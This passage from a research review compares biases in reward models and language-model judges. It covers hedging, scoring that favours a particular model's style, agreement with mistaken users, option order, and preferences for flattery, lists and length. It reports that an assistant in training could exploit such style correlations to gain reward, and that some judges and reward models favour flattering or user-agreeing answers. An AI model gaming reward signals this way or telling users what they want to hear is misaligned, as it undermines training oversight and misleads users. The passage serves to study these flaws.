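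Skywork-V2 on Llama rarely flips here, yet in the hedging test it prefers an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one 99% of the time on GSM8K-MC. A likely reason is that the quality margins differ. Zhou and colleagues use full-length answers, and this reward model usually scores the better one much higher. In the hedging test the answers differ by a few words, and when both are wrong there may be no quality difference to outweigh the tone.

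Zhou and colleagues also trained their own 7B reward models. Adding pairs in which the worse answer carried the biasing cue cut the overall share of flips from 33.3% to 14.4% with the same loss function. The training pairs and the test use the same list of cues, which inflates the result, but the drop is larger than any difference in hedging between the two Skywork sizes.

### Scores that favour a familiar style

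Reward models may also favor phrasing that resembles a particular language model's. Fein and colleagues call this model-style sensitivity. Much preference data consists of text from a few popular models, and a reward model could learn their style along with what makes an answer good.

To measure it, they ask how probable an answer is under a given language model m, compared with other language models. For an answer y to prompt x, they compute

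s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

The division by bytes makes long and short answers comparable, and it avoids depending on tokens, which each model family divides differently. A high s_m alone would show only that the text is ordinary, because every language model assigns high probability to common phrases. They therefore subtract the median over the rest of a panel of ten models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

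Suppose a 1,000-byte answer has a log-probability of −250 under model m, so s_m is −0.25, and the median s for the other nine models is −0.30. Then Δs_m is +0.05, and the answer is more typical of m than of the others. Fein and colleagues computed Δs_m for 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user prompts, then correlated it with each reward model's scores.

The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for all five reward models. It was 0.12 for the 0.6B Qwen model and 0.09 for the 8B one.

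| Language model m | Correlation with 0.6B reward model's scores | Correlation with 8B reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.20 | −0.02 |
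| Average absolute value | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The whole improvement comes from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the larger reward model, the correlation with Qwen2.5-0.5B almost disappears, and the correlation with Qwen2.5-7B weakens but remains the strongest of the ten. Averaged over the other eight, the absolute correlation is 0.08 at both reward model sizes, so the larger one is no less sensitive to style there.

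The strongest correlations, between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value, correspond to roughly 4% to 16% of the variance in how answers rank. An assistant in training could exploit an association this strong if it really is about style.

Answer quality could explain some of this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B is a much better writer than Qwen2.5-0.5B, so answers that are unusually probable under the 7B model may simply be better answers. The 0.6B reward model's positive correlation with the 7B model and negative correlation with the 0.5B model fit this explanation well. Subtracting the panel's median removes what is probable under all the models, but not differences in their competence. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, and Fein and colleagues themselves criticise pooled correlations as a guide to selection when they discuss length.

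The table gives little support for the idea that reward models favour the style of their own base model. The 8B reward model is built on Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlate more strongly with resemblance to Llama-3.1-8B (0.17) than to Qwen3-8B (0.06). The associations seem to vary by model generation instead, since DeBERTa's scores rise with resemblance to the two Llama 2 models and Skywork-Llama-8B's fall.

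### Agreement with users and the order of options

The largest difference between the two sizes is in agreement with a mistaken user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's opinion. The 0.6B model agreed with the user 43% of the time and the 8B model 24%. When the user suggested the right answer, the 0.6B model agreed 84% of the time and the 8B model 96%. Part of the gap reflects knowledge, because some of the smaller model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses among a few options, and a user's suggestion can easily change a guess. Model family matters at least as much as size, since AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with the mistaken user 58% of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B 31%. In assistants, by contrast, agreement tends to rise with scale, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*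 (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that such trends depend on the setting, with model family, preference data and test design all possible confounders. Better data did not help on the test by Zhou and colleagues, where the old and new Skywork models on the same Llama base switched to the agreeable answer almost equally often (13.6% and 13.7%).

The order of answer options has no connection to quality. Fein and colleagues moved the right answer through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 17.2 points at 0.6B to 7.8 at 8B on GSM8K-MC, and it also fell on PlausibleQA and BigBench. On MMLU it was small at both sizes and slightly higher for the larger model (2.0 against 1.4).

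### Presentation effects in language-model judges

People also often use general-purpose language models as judges by prompting them to compare two answers. Many of these models are far larger than the reward models discussed here, so they should have few of these biases if size alone removed them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested both kinds of model with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models ranged from 2B to 27B parameters and shared the same training data. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that varied jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that varied list formatting, a less subtle feature. These averages combine all four reward models, so they can't show whether the 27B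 model did better than the 2B one.

Three general-purpose judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, scored answers lower when they contained expressions of certainty or uncertainty, and that expressions of uncertainty lowered scores more.

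*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for such effects without starting from a fixed list of features. It takes 1,830 cases in which people and model judges clearly disagreed, extracts features that might explain the disagreement, and then rewrites answers to measure how often each feature reverses a judge's choice. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of judgements on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

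Lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's judgements, and changes of length reversed 36.6% in a separate test. The length result is compatible with Soumik's finding in *Judging the Judges* that GPT-4o was almost neutral about length, because a judge can reverse its judgements often without consistently favouring longer or shorter answers. Soumik also found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise answers, while Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer ones. The strongest bias in that study was a preference for Markdown over plain prose, which all five judges showed to some degree.

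These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the judges differ in training and most of their developers don't publish parameter counts. In the assertiveness test by Zhou and colleagues, the stronger general-purpose judges rarely flipped their rankings. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped 5.9% and DeepSeek-R1 flipped 11.6%, compared with 35.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger capacity and broader knowledge help. But Qwen3-8B flipped 17.7% as a prompted judge, while the Skywork-V2 reward model built on the same 8B base flipped 7.0%, less than DeepSeek-R1, which has many times the parameters.
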